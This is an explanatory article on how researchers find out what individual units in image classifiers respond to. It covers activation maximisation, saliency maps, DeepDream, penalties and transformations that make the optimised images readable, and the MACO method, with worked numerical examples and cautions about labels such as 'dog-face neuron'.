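# Finding out what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to, by activation maximisation and input perturbation

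## What a unit in an image classifier is, and what it means to say it responds to dog faces

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as beagle, teapot or fire engine. Most of the classifiers whose inner workings researchers have studied are convolutional neural networks. Such a network has thousands of small computing elements, called units or neurons, between the input pixels and the output scores, and each unit outputs a number for every photograph. Training adjusts the whole network until its scores agree with human labels. Nobody decides in advance what each unit should compute, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it responds to.

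Researchers have two main ways of finding out what a unit responds to. In activation maximisation, they change an image step by step to raise the unit's output, then look at the resulting image. In input perturbation, they cover or alter part of a real photograph and record how the unit's output changes. Either method usually leads to a short label, such as "dog-face neuron", which is a stronger claim than it seems.

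### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, takes a grid of 227 by 227 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 363 weights, 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 colours deep. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at the same position, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then shifts the filter four pixels and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 55 positions in each direction, so it produces a 55 by 55 grid of numbers, called a channel.

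Before the numbers travel further, a step with the name ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets the negative ones to zero:

activation = max(0, bias + sum of weight × pixel value)

A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half is an edge detector. It gives a large activation where the image goes from bright to dark, and usually zero on a plain wall.

Filters in later layers work the same way, but they run over the channels of the layer below instead of the three colours. They can combine edges into corners, and corners and textures into eyes. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it at a given position. It is 11 by 11 pixels in AlexNet's first layer and grows with each layer, since a 3 by 3 filter on top of another 3 by 3 filter depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood,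 widen it further.

A channel applies the same filter at every position, so one that responds to a dog's nose at the top left of a photograph also responds to the same nose at the bottom right. Researchers therefore usually treat the whole channel as one unit and average its activation over positions. This also leaves far fewer units to study. AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons if every position counts separately, whereas *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, reports a little over 5,000 channels in InceptionV1, a larger network.

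AlexNet ends in three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes in every number from the layer below. The last of these has one unit per category, and the output of that unit is the category's logit, a raw score S that can be any number, positive or negative. A final formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P(beagle) = exp S(beagle) / sum of exp S over all categories

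According to *Learned Features*, units in the first layers respond to edges and simple textures, those in later layers to more complex textures and patterns, and those in the last convolutional layers to objects or parts of objects. What the late units respond to depends on the training pictures. *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes a network trained to recognise written words. Its early units responded most strongly to dark oriented lines and curves, and its late units to fragments of words.

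### ImageNet and its dogs

Most of this research uses training pictures from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The contest that AlexNet won used a fixed part of it. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), that part has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class. Many of the photographs show dogs because in 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether algorithms could tell very similar things apart.

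The ImageNet contest has 118 classes of domestic dog, although the usual figure, which Russakovsky and colleagues also give, is 120 breeds. The class numbers in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) run through the domestic dogs from Japanese spaniel at 152 to Mexican hairless at 268, and Chihuahua comes just before them at 151. The official list, ImageNet's *browse synsets*, has separate classes for the dingo, the African hunting dog, and several wolves and foxes. The figure of 120 probably comes from a separate task on "120 dog sub-classes", which ImageNet (2012) announced for that year's contest. Domestic dogs make up almost 12 per cent of the classes, or roughly 86,000 to 153,000 training photographs.

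An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, so it makes sense that many of its units respond to dogs. *Learned Features* reports 95 dog channels in VGG, another well-known ImageNet classifier, with 91 of them in a single layer of 512 channels. The count uses an overlap score with a low cut-off, so some of the 95 may be weak detectors. The same chapter mentions a dog channel that became a waterfall channel after researchers retrained its network to classify scenes. Dog units are common in this literature because ImageNet contains many dogs, and there is no reason to expect as many in networks trained on other images.

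Researchers have examined InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, more closely than any other network. A team at Google won the 2014 contest with it. The network has 22 layers, most of them grouped into nine blocks labelled 3a to 5b. A name such as 4b:409 means channel 409 of block 4b.

### Where the preferred stimulus comes from

Neuroscientists were studying what single neurons respond to long before deep networks existed. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They projected light and dark spots into the cat's eye and listened to the cell over a loudspeaker, but for a long time they heard nothing of interest. Then, as *The life of the cortical column* retells it, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it and "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the thin moving shadow cast by the edge of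 the slide, a line at a particular angle, and the dot was irrelevant.

Hubel and Wiesel then presented bars of light and darkness at many orientations. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* summarises their results: most cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a particular region of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field, and to a preferred orientation within it. The image that a cell responds to most strongly came to be called its preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) connects this work to research on cells further along the visual pathway that respond to faces, or even to one particular actress.

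Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, brought the idea to deep networks and gave it the name activation maximisation. They compared their work openly with the study of single neurons in the brain. One could look for a unit's preferred stimulus among existing images, they wrote, but then one has to choose how many images to keep and guess what they have in common. So they dropped the restriction to existing images and posed an optimisation problem. With the network's weights fixed, and h(x) standing for the unit's activation on an image x, find

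x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values at ρ. Without it, one could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer unit, whose input is a weighted sum of pixels, the solution is the unit's filter, scaled to length ρ. No such formula exists for deeper units, so Erhan and colleagues searched for a solution by gradient ascent, changing the image in small steps that each raise the activation.

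Their networks were very different from today's classifiers. They were deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn from images without labels, and they were trained on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. The method worked better on these than its inventors expected. Most runs for a given unit produced roughly the same pattern from nine random starting images. They also tested each unit's best pattern on other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they were made for. With 20 by 20 pixel patches, though, the runs no longer converged on one solution, and they doubted that simple pictures of deep units would still be possible with large images.

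Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to a network much like AlexNet and got recognisable images for ImageNet classes. They say they were the first to do so. The method was less successful at producing images specific to one unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the hartebeest output is likely to excite the impala output strongly too, because the two antelopes look so alike, and that other units in the layer may even end up with higher activations than the target.

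Biologists now use activation maximisation too. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) synthesises images by gradient ascent on a computer model of each neuron, to find what excites cells in the macaque visual cortex most and least. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning, which is a reason to be wary of simple labels. A single cell might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

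### Three claims in one label

Someone who calls a unit a dog-face neuron usually means that dog faces excite it, that little else does, and that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Some of these claims can be true of a unit while others are false, as an invented example shows.

A channel can respond strongly to dog faces and still be poorly described as a "dog-face neuron", even if every picture on the researcher's screen supports that name. Suppose a channel D in a late layer has an average activation of 8 on close-ups of dog faces and below 1 on most other photographs. Its top-activating photographs are all dogs, and its optimised image shows two dark eyes over a dark nose. But suppose D detects only two dark round spots above a third one, on a lighter background. A teddy bear would then also give 8, as would a bowling ball with its finger holes turned to the camera. Few of these would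 appear among the top photographs, because ImageNet has 118 classes of domestic dog and one of teddy bear. Suppose also that the layers above D give it almost no weight on the paths to the dog logits and a large weight on the path to the teddy bear logit. If the researcher ablates D by holding its output at zero, the classifier names dogs as well as before but starts to miss teddy bears.

The natural evidence that a unit responds to dog faces is the photographs that activate it most, together with an image optimised to activate it. Photographs alone are ambiguous because objects often appear together. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bird on a branch, where the unit may be responding to either, and *Learned Features* gives that of a dog with a tennis ball. Hubel and Wiesel's slide, which had both a dot and an edge, raised the same problem. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev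 and Schubert, 2017) gives this ambiguity as a main reason to optimise an image from noise. The procedure adds what raises the activation, so a tennis ball should not appear merely because it is often near dogs. Covering the ball in a photograph, and then the dog, directly tests which one the unit responds to.

It is harder to establish whether little else excites the unit. That takes a broad sample of other photographs, including those that excite the unit only moderately, because neither the top photographs nor a single optimised image can show it. The result also depends heavily on how common dogs are in the sample. Suppose a unit fires on 90 per cent of dog photographs and 10 per cent of all others. In 1,000 photographs with ImageNet's share of dogs, it fires on about 106 dogs and 88 other things, so it looks like a dog unit with some noise. In a collection with 10 dogs per thousand,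 the same unit fires on 9 dogs and 99 other things. A real example of a unit that responds to other things is 4a:143 in InceptionV1. Its optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, but Olah and colleagues found that it responds mostly to fur texture, and that a spoon with a similar texture and colour also excites it.

Pictures of any sort reveal very little about whether a network uses a unit. To find that out, a researcher has to ablate the unit or follow the weights that lead from it to the logits. In a layer with 91 dog channels, ablating one may change almost nothing even if the network uses all of them, so a null result is weak evidence that a unit is unused. Accuracy does not depend on readable units, so a network can recognise dogs without a unit that anyone would label "dog". *Learned Features* recounts an experiment in which researchers replaced the 256 channels of one layer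 with 256 mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The network could still tell classes apart equally well, but fewer channels matched a human concept. Whether a given network relies on the readable units it does have must be tested case by case.

### What a unit responds to, and which pixels mattered

Saliency maps often appear beside optimised images and are easy to confuse with them. A saliency map marks the pixels in a single photograph that a particular output is most sensitive to. Olah and colleagues call this line of work attribution and distinguish it from feature visualisation, which produces examples of what a unit responds to in general.

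Simonyan and colleagues introduced both kinds of picture for ImageNet classifiers in the same paper, and their reasoning shows how the two differ. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel counts in every photograph. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but it behaves approximately like one close to any given photograph. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass computes all of them. A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value among its three colour derivatives. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

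Saliency maps tend to highlight the object. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 contest. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 for the winner, but their network was trained without any information about where objects are. They warn that a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. One can also compute a map for a hidden unit by using the unit's activation in place of the class score. *DNNBrain*, a software toolbox for comparing networks with brains, provides saliency maps, optimised images and the photographs that activate a unit most, for any unit.

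A map that highlights a terrier's face shows that the face mattered for that output in that photograph. It does not show whether a cat's face would have worked as well, and a map of the terrier logit does not show which hidden units carried the information. The local result can also differ from one photograph to the next. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022) reports an experiment of this kind on living cells. The researchers estimated which small change to an image would most increase a retinal neuron's response. For some cells, that change varied systematically with the starting image, so no single most exciting image could summarise what those cells do.

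## Choosing a target and optimising an image for it

Activation maximisation uses the same kind of derivatives as a saliency map, but to change the image. The program brightens a pixel if a slight increase in brightness would raise the unit's activation, and darkens it if the increase would lower the activation. It then recalculates the derivatives for the altered image and repeats the process, often a thousand times or more. The researcher chooses which number to raise and which image to start from, and both choices affect the final image.

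### The basic algorithm

Leaving aside any limit on the pixel values, the objective is again the image x with the highest activation, written here as a(x):

x* = arg max a(x)

The program searches for it by gradient ascent, repeating the update

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x contains one derivative for every pixel value, and the step size η scales the change made to the image at each step. Nguyen and colleagues point out that training a network involves almost the same calculation, except that here the image is adjusted while the weights stay fixed.

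In each iteration, the program first runs the current image through the network up to the target unit and records the unit's activation. This is the forward pass. The backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the unit down to the pixels. For AlexNet this yields 154,587 derivatives, one for each colour value in a 227 by 227 image. The program multiplies them by η and adds the result to the image. Some programs normalise the gradient first. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, Google's sample code for one version of the method, scales each step so that pixel values change by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

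After the step, some pixel values may be too high or too low to display. The program can clip them to the permitted range or rescale the whole image to a fixed length. Erhan and colleagues rescaled after every step, to the average length of the images in their dataset. They also tried keeping the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, but the results were worse. They stopped each run once the activation had almost stopped rising. Later researchers often fix the number of steps in advance. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000, and the pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560.

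An image of only two pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let the unit be

a(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2)

and keep x at length 1, so that x₁² + x₂² = 1. At the starting image (1, 0) the activation is 3 − 2 = 1. The gradient is (3, 4) wherever the unit is active, so a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). That image has length 1.36, and dividing by the length gives (0.956, 0.294), where the activation is about 2.04. Three more rounds raise it to 2.56, 2.80 and 2.91. The maximum is 3, at (0.6, 0.8). There the image is an exact scaled copy of the weights, so a further step only lengthens it and the rescaling undoes the change. Without the fixed length there would be no maximum at all, and every step would add another 2.5.

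The search can also fail to start. At (−1, 0) the weighted sum is −5, so the ReLU outputs 0, the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Erhan and colleagues maximised the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before the nonlinearity, which avoids this problem. In the example, that sum rises from −5 to −2.62, then to −0.23, and the unit becomes active at the third step, when the sum reaches 1.37.

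The gradient of a unit deep in a real network changes with the image, because units in the layers below switch on and off. Gradient ascent can therefore end at a local maximum, an image that activates the unit more than any similar image does, but perhaps less than some very different image would.

### Which number to raise

The algorithm works for any quantity that a program can differentiate with respect to the pixels, so a single unit is only one possible target.

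| Target | Quantity to maximise | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| One position in a channel | The activation at that position | Seeing one copy of a pattern |
| A whole channel | The average activation over all positions | Labelling a unit |
| A direction | A weighted combination of a layer's units | Studying units that work together |
| A whole layer | The sum of the squared activations | DeepDream |
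| A class, before softmax | The logit | Picturing a class |
| A class, after softmax | The probability | Picturing what sets a class apart |

With a single position as the target, only the pixels in its receptive field receive any gradient, so the rest of the image doesn't change. A channel target averages activations across the whole image, so each extra copy of the pattern raises it, and the resulting images tend to be full of repeats, most obviously in early layers. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes its images for block 3a of InceptionV1 as a tiling of small receptive fields. Someone who reads such an image as one large texture will overestimate the size of the unit's receptive field.

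Directions matter because a network may spread one property over many units. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues added together two units, one that responds to mosaics and one that responds to black-and-white images, and the image optimised for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random directions, many of which looked interpretable, though a smaller share than of single units.

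Other researchers first work out which direction they want. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes optimised images for concept activation vectors, directions that stand for a chosen concept such as "boat" or "horse". Its target is

f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the list of the layer's activations and v is the concept's direction. Dividing by ‖f(x)‖ means that the image gains nothing by exciting every unit in the layer equally more, since only the proportions between them count. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a set of features, few of which are active for any one image.

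A target can also include activity to avoid. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts human brain activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex. When they maximised only the predicted activity of one brain region, the images tended to excite many regions at once, so they subtracted the average predicted activity over the rest of the cortex. Subtraction can also be used for two classifier units that respond to similar things, but the image then shows what separates the units and may leave out features that both respond to.

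### Class images, and why the logit is the usual target

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman chose output units for their ImageNet pictures in 2013, which spared them a difficulty. The training labels told them which unit belonged to which class. In an earlier project, on a network that had learned without labels, researchers needed a separate set of labelled images to find the right neuron. Simonyan and colleagues maximised

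S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S is the logit of the class. The second term penalises large pixel values and takes the place of Erhan's fixed length. They started from an image of zeros. Their network expected images with the average training image already subtracted, so zero stood for an average picture, and they added the average back at the end. The results combined several aspects of a class's appearance in one image, which no single photograph would do.

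Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit of a class rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. Suppose a network has only two classes, and an image gives beagle and teapot a logit of 5 each, so that both have a probability of 0.5. Raising the beagle logit to 8 lifts the probability of beagle to 0.95. Lowering the teapot logit to 2 has the same effect, but need not add anything that looks like a beagle. An ImageNet network has 999 other logits to lower. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less striking. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits.

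Whether this is the real reason is less clear. The gradient of the probability P of class c is

∂P(c)/∂x = P(c) · [∂S(c)/∂x − Σ P(j) · ∂S(j)/∂x]

with the sum running over all classes j. For an image of noise, P(c) may be around 0.001, and this factor shrinks the whole gradient. The poor pictures could simply be the product of a search that hardly moves. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor and leaves the bracket as it is, including the reward for lowering other classes. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm worked well in their own earlier research, which points to the small factor as the culprit. But that research also used a learned image model, which improves pictures whatever the target. Olah and colleagues found the logarithm no better than the plain probability. The evidence conflicts, and researchers prefer the logit mostly because it works.

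An image optimised for a single logit is a poor guide to how the network distinguishes two similar-looking classes, such as hartebeest and impala. To investigate that distinction, Nguyen and colleagues suggest maximising one logit while minimising the other.

Class images can also show that a network has learned something besides the object. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated pictures of dumbbells that had muscular arms attached. They suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Optimising from noise should leave out things that merely appear near the object, such as a tennis ball near a dog, but it keeps an arm if the arm raises the dumbbell score.

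### DeepDream and its dogs

*Inceptionism* also presented the pictures that became famous as DeepDream. The target is a whole layer, and the search starts from a photograph. The sample code raises the sum of the squared activations in the layer. Half that sum has the gradient

Σ a(k) · ∂a(k)/∂x

where k runs over the layer's units. Each unit therefore influences the image in proportion to its current activation. Suppose a cloud gives a bird unit an activation of 4 and a fish unit an activation of 1. The bird unit's gradient then counts four times as much, the cloud becomes more like a bird, and on the next pass the bird unit's activation is higher still. After enough passes there is a detailed bird in the sky.

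The choice of layer determines what kind of detail appears. Early layers add strokes and ornaments, and later ones add eyes, animals and buildings. The sample code uses block 4c of InceptionV1 by default. It takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, each 1.4 times the previous one, so that structures of different sizes appear. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the details also depend on the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. If the program feeds each result back in after a slight zoom, the original photograph eventually becomes irrelevant.

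Mordvintsev made the first of these pictures one night in May 2015, from the cat half of a photograph of a cat and a beagle. Miller, in *DeepDream*, describes it as a beast with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches, and dog features all over its body. Dogs kept appearing in pictures other people made with the network's later layers.

*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) gives two reasons why dogs appear so often in DeepDream images. The first is the large share of dogs in ImageNet, which cannot be the full explanation because most ImageNet images show something else. The second is that dogs of every breed share eyes, snouts and fur. Household objects also fill many ImageNet classes but appear less often in DeepDream images, perhaps because objects such as a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common visually. When many channels in a layer respond to parts of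 dogs, as in VGG, a single dog head raises a large part of the layer's total activation at once.

Changing the training set is a good way to test this account. Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the procedure from random noise on a version of InceptionV1 trained to classify places, and it produced images of buildings. The network's design was the same and there was no photograph to suggest a subject, so the buildings must have come from the training. A DeepDream picture full of dogs is therefore weak evidence for labelling any particular unit, because it shows which patterns excite the layer as a whole.

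### Why unconstrained optimisation gives noise

If the program maximises only the activation, the result usually looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues print such an image for the bell pepper output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, though no person would. The noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning that values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues could not remove it by tuning the step size. Some of what the unit normally responds to did appear after very long runs, but the noise still dominated. *Probing the Probes* reports the same problem when the target is a direction.

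These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case in which a classifier labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Gradient ascent on the ostrich score can produce such an image. Unlike in activation maximisation, the search starts from a photograph of a bus and stops while the picture still looks like one.

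Both effects are possible because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that a unit's derivatives have an average size of 0.001 per brightness level. Changing all 154,587 of AlexNet's input values by one level, each in the direction that increases the activation, would raise it by about 155 if the derivatives stayed the same, and nobody would see the difference. To draw a dog's ear, however, the program has to change large groups of neighbouring pixels together, and only a small fraction of the possible changes do that.

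The structure of the network adds a pattern of its own. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) demonstrates this with a 16 by 16 image and a filter of four weights:

1   1
1  −1

The filter has a stride of 2, so it moves two pixels at a time. Its placements never overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. If the target is the sum of the filter's outputs, three pixels in every block of four have a derivative of 1 and the fourth has a derivative of −1. Gradient ascent would brighten the three and darken the fourth at each step, producing a regular grid across the image. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights and have the same derivative, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so no grid would form there.

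Real networks have the same unevenness in a milder form. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so some pixels away from the border lie under nine placements of a filter and others under six or only four. The unevenness is more extreme in ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used networks that contain filters one pixel wide with a stride of 2. As *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes, these filters skip three quarters of their input, and the skipped positions receive no gradient through them.

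Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, has a similar effect. On the backward pass, that value receives the whole gradient and its neighbours receive none. In the experiments of *Saliency strikes back* (2023), the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which shares the gradient evenly, made this content much weaker.

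These experiments tested single gradients, mainly for saliency maps, and a search of a thousand steps could behave differently. Olah and colleagues think strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation but say they do not fully understand the noise. An image has so many pixels that noise could appear even if the network's gradients were perfectly smooth. Nearly all practical versions of the method therefore restrict the image, for instance by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels or by shifting the image at random before each step.

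### Starting points and restarts

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so the result may depend on the starting image. Most researchers start from random noise. A fixed start, such as Simonyan's image of zeros, makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't show what other starts would have produced. Starting from a photograph leaves its shapes in the result, as in DeepDream.

The usual check is to run the search several times. Erhan and colleagues ran it nine times per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. Their runs mostly agreed, and the activations were close together. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge in image classifiers too. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the picture is an accident of one run, but a quite different kind of image that none of the starts reached might also excite the unit.

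When the runs differ, the image with the highest activation may not be the most representative. Bladon and Bent ran five searches of 3,000 steps for each of seven brain regions. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, all five images contained facial features, in varying arrangements. The image with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the clearest face had a lower activation. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by eye from several runs.

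This evidence comes from one region in a model of the brain, and the two researchers judged the clarity themselves. Still, the bell pepper static is cruder evidence of the same problem in classifiers, where an unreadable image can produce a very high activation. Bladon and Bent also knew that the region ought to prefer faces, so they knew what to look for when choosing images by eye. With an unlabelled unit, a researcher who picks the clearest image may only be picking the one that best fits a first guess.

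Bladon and Bent's results for another region show that agreement between runs does not establish what the images mean either. The parahippocampal place area responds to scenes and buildings, and its five images resembled one another more closely than those of any other region. All five showed straight, mostly parallel lines. Bladon and Bent declined to interpret these as buildings or scenes, although the region's known preference would have made that easy.

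They also compared the optimised faces with a portrait photograph. Their strongest image raised the predicted activity of the face area to 0.339, about four times the photograph's 0.080, though the ratio is rough because they used only one photograph. Part of the extra activity may come from texture that has nothing to do with faces, even when an optimised image has recognisable eyes and a nose. Publishing all the runs, with their activations beside those of some photographs, would let readers see how much depended on the choice of picture.

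## Keeping the optimised image readable: penalties, transformations and learned image models

Unconstrained optimisation produces noisy images. Researchers have many methods for reducing this noise, which *Feature Visualization* orders from weak to strong. The weakest penalise fine detail or randomly shift and rotate the image. Stronger ones use a model that has learned what photographs look like, and the strongest searches only among real photographs. Stronger methods produce more natural images, but more of what those images show comes from sources other than the unit.

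### Penalties on fine detail

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) from the activation:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels along every row and down every column. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has three differences of 1, so it scores 3. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same pixel values but only one difference of 1, so it scores 1.

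Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for the first row and 4 for the second. With λ = 0.2 the totals are 4.4 and 3.8, so the program selects the stripes. With λ = 1 the totals are 2 and 3, so it selects the single edge. The unit is the same in both cases, so the picture depends on a constant the researcher chose.

Some versions of the penalty square the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours soft transitions over sharp edges. The rows 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 both score 1 with absolute differences, but squaring lowers the second row's score to ⅓.

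Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect, since fine patterns then survive only if the gradient restores them every time. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One blur turns a long row of alternating 0s and 1s into a uniform 0.5, but only softens the edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1.

Both remedies weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, preserves edges slightly better. Some researchers blur the gradient instead of the image, so fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. All these methods make the image smoother, so they are most misleading for units that respond to fine textures such as fur or wire mesh.

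### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

A second family of remedies alters the image slightly before each step. The program then maximises an average over random transformations τ:

x* = arg max E[a(τ(x))]

Random shifts, known as jitter, work well because much of the static depends on where each pixel lies under the network's filters. The 2 by 2 filter with a stride of 2, described earlier, gives three pixels in every block of four a derivative of 1 and the fourth a derivative of −1, so gradient ascent produces a grid. If the program first shifts the image at random by zero or one pixel in each direction, every pixel occupies each of the four places equally often. All pixels then have the same average derivative, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the grid disappears.

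A drawing of an eye still looks like an eye after a shift of a few pixels or a turn of a few degrees. Olah and colleagues found that applying even small transformations like these during optimisation makes the image much more readable, especially together with a penalty on fine detail. But because the image is optimised to tolerate these changes, it will make a unit that responds only to one exact angle or size look less selective than it is.

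### Adjusting waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves. Broad waves make up the large areas of light and dark, and narrow waves make up the fine detail. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. Broad waves are much stronger than narrow ones in photographs. A program can adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that the same size of adjustment changes each wave in proportion to its usual strength in photographs.

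A two-pixel image has only two waves, the average m (brightness) and half the difference d (contrast), so x₁ = m + d and x₂ = m − d. Suppose the activation rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂. Its derivative is 3 − 1 = 2 for m and 3 + 1 = 4 for d, so ordinary gradient ascent changes the contrast twice as much as the brightness. Now suppose m varies five times as much as d across photographs, and we optimise u and d, where m = 5u. The derivative for u is 5 × 2 = 10, and m changes five times as much as u, so the brightness changes by 50 for every 4 that the contrast changes.

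The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and replaced the three values with three uncorrelated mixtures of them.

Both changes alter the route that gradient ascent takes, and possibly the local maximum where it stops, but they don't rule out any image or change which one has the highest activation. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images kept improving slowly however many steps they allowed, which suggests that the search had not finished. But the waves also seemed to reduce the static when they used no other remedy.

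The pictures in *Feature Visualization* became the usual standard of comparison for later methods. Each took 2,560 steps in this colour-decorrelated Fourier space, using Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the borders.
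2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor picked at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

This method includes no information about the shape of a dog, so if an eye and a snout appear, they must come from the network. This makes the pictures relatively trustworthy, even though they look strange.

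### MACO: fixing the amount of fine detail

The 2017 recipe works poorly on many newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the class units of a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into square patches and combines information from all of them at once, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The images had far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs, and extra transformations did not fix this. Older networks such as VGG did not have the problem.

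Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Fel and colleagues set every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimise only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, r is the list of magnitudes and φ is the list of phases. The method is called magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. People recognise objects mainly by phase, because an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. MACO has no λ to tune and needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops. A run takes 256 steps.

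Every MACO image contains the same total amount of fine detail as an average photograph, because the method adjusts only the phases, which can gather detail in one place but cannot add or remove any. MACO is therefore a poor fit for a unit that responds to clear sky, which has little fine detail, or dense mesh, which has a lot. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images.

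The tests of MACO covered 500 class units in each of three networks. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images from a ResNet, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the 2017 method. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48 to 84 per cent for MACO and 25 to 62 per cent for the 2017 method. MACO images were also closer to real photographs of the class on two measures, although the ResNet's gain on one of them, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better), was slight, at 312.66 against 318.15.

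Images that looked more natural excited the units less. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the full method reached a logit of about 5. Removing the crops and the noise raised the logit to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. A readable MACO image can therefore produce an activation far below the maximum it is supposed to represent.

Fel and colleagues also ran a user study and analysed answers from 174 people. Participants looked at optimised images for a class unit, then at two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered. They then chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 to 2.5 compared with seeing no optimised images. Images from the 2017 method gave no significant improvement. The vision transformer was the hardest network to interpret.

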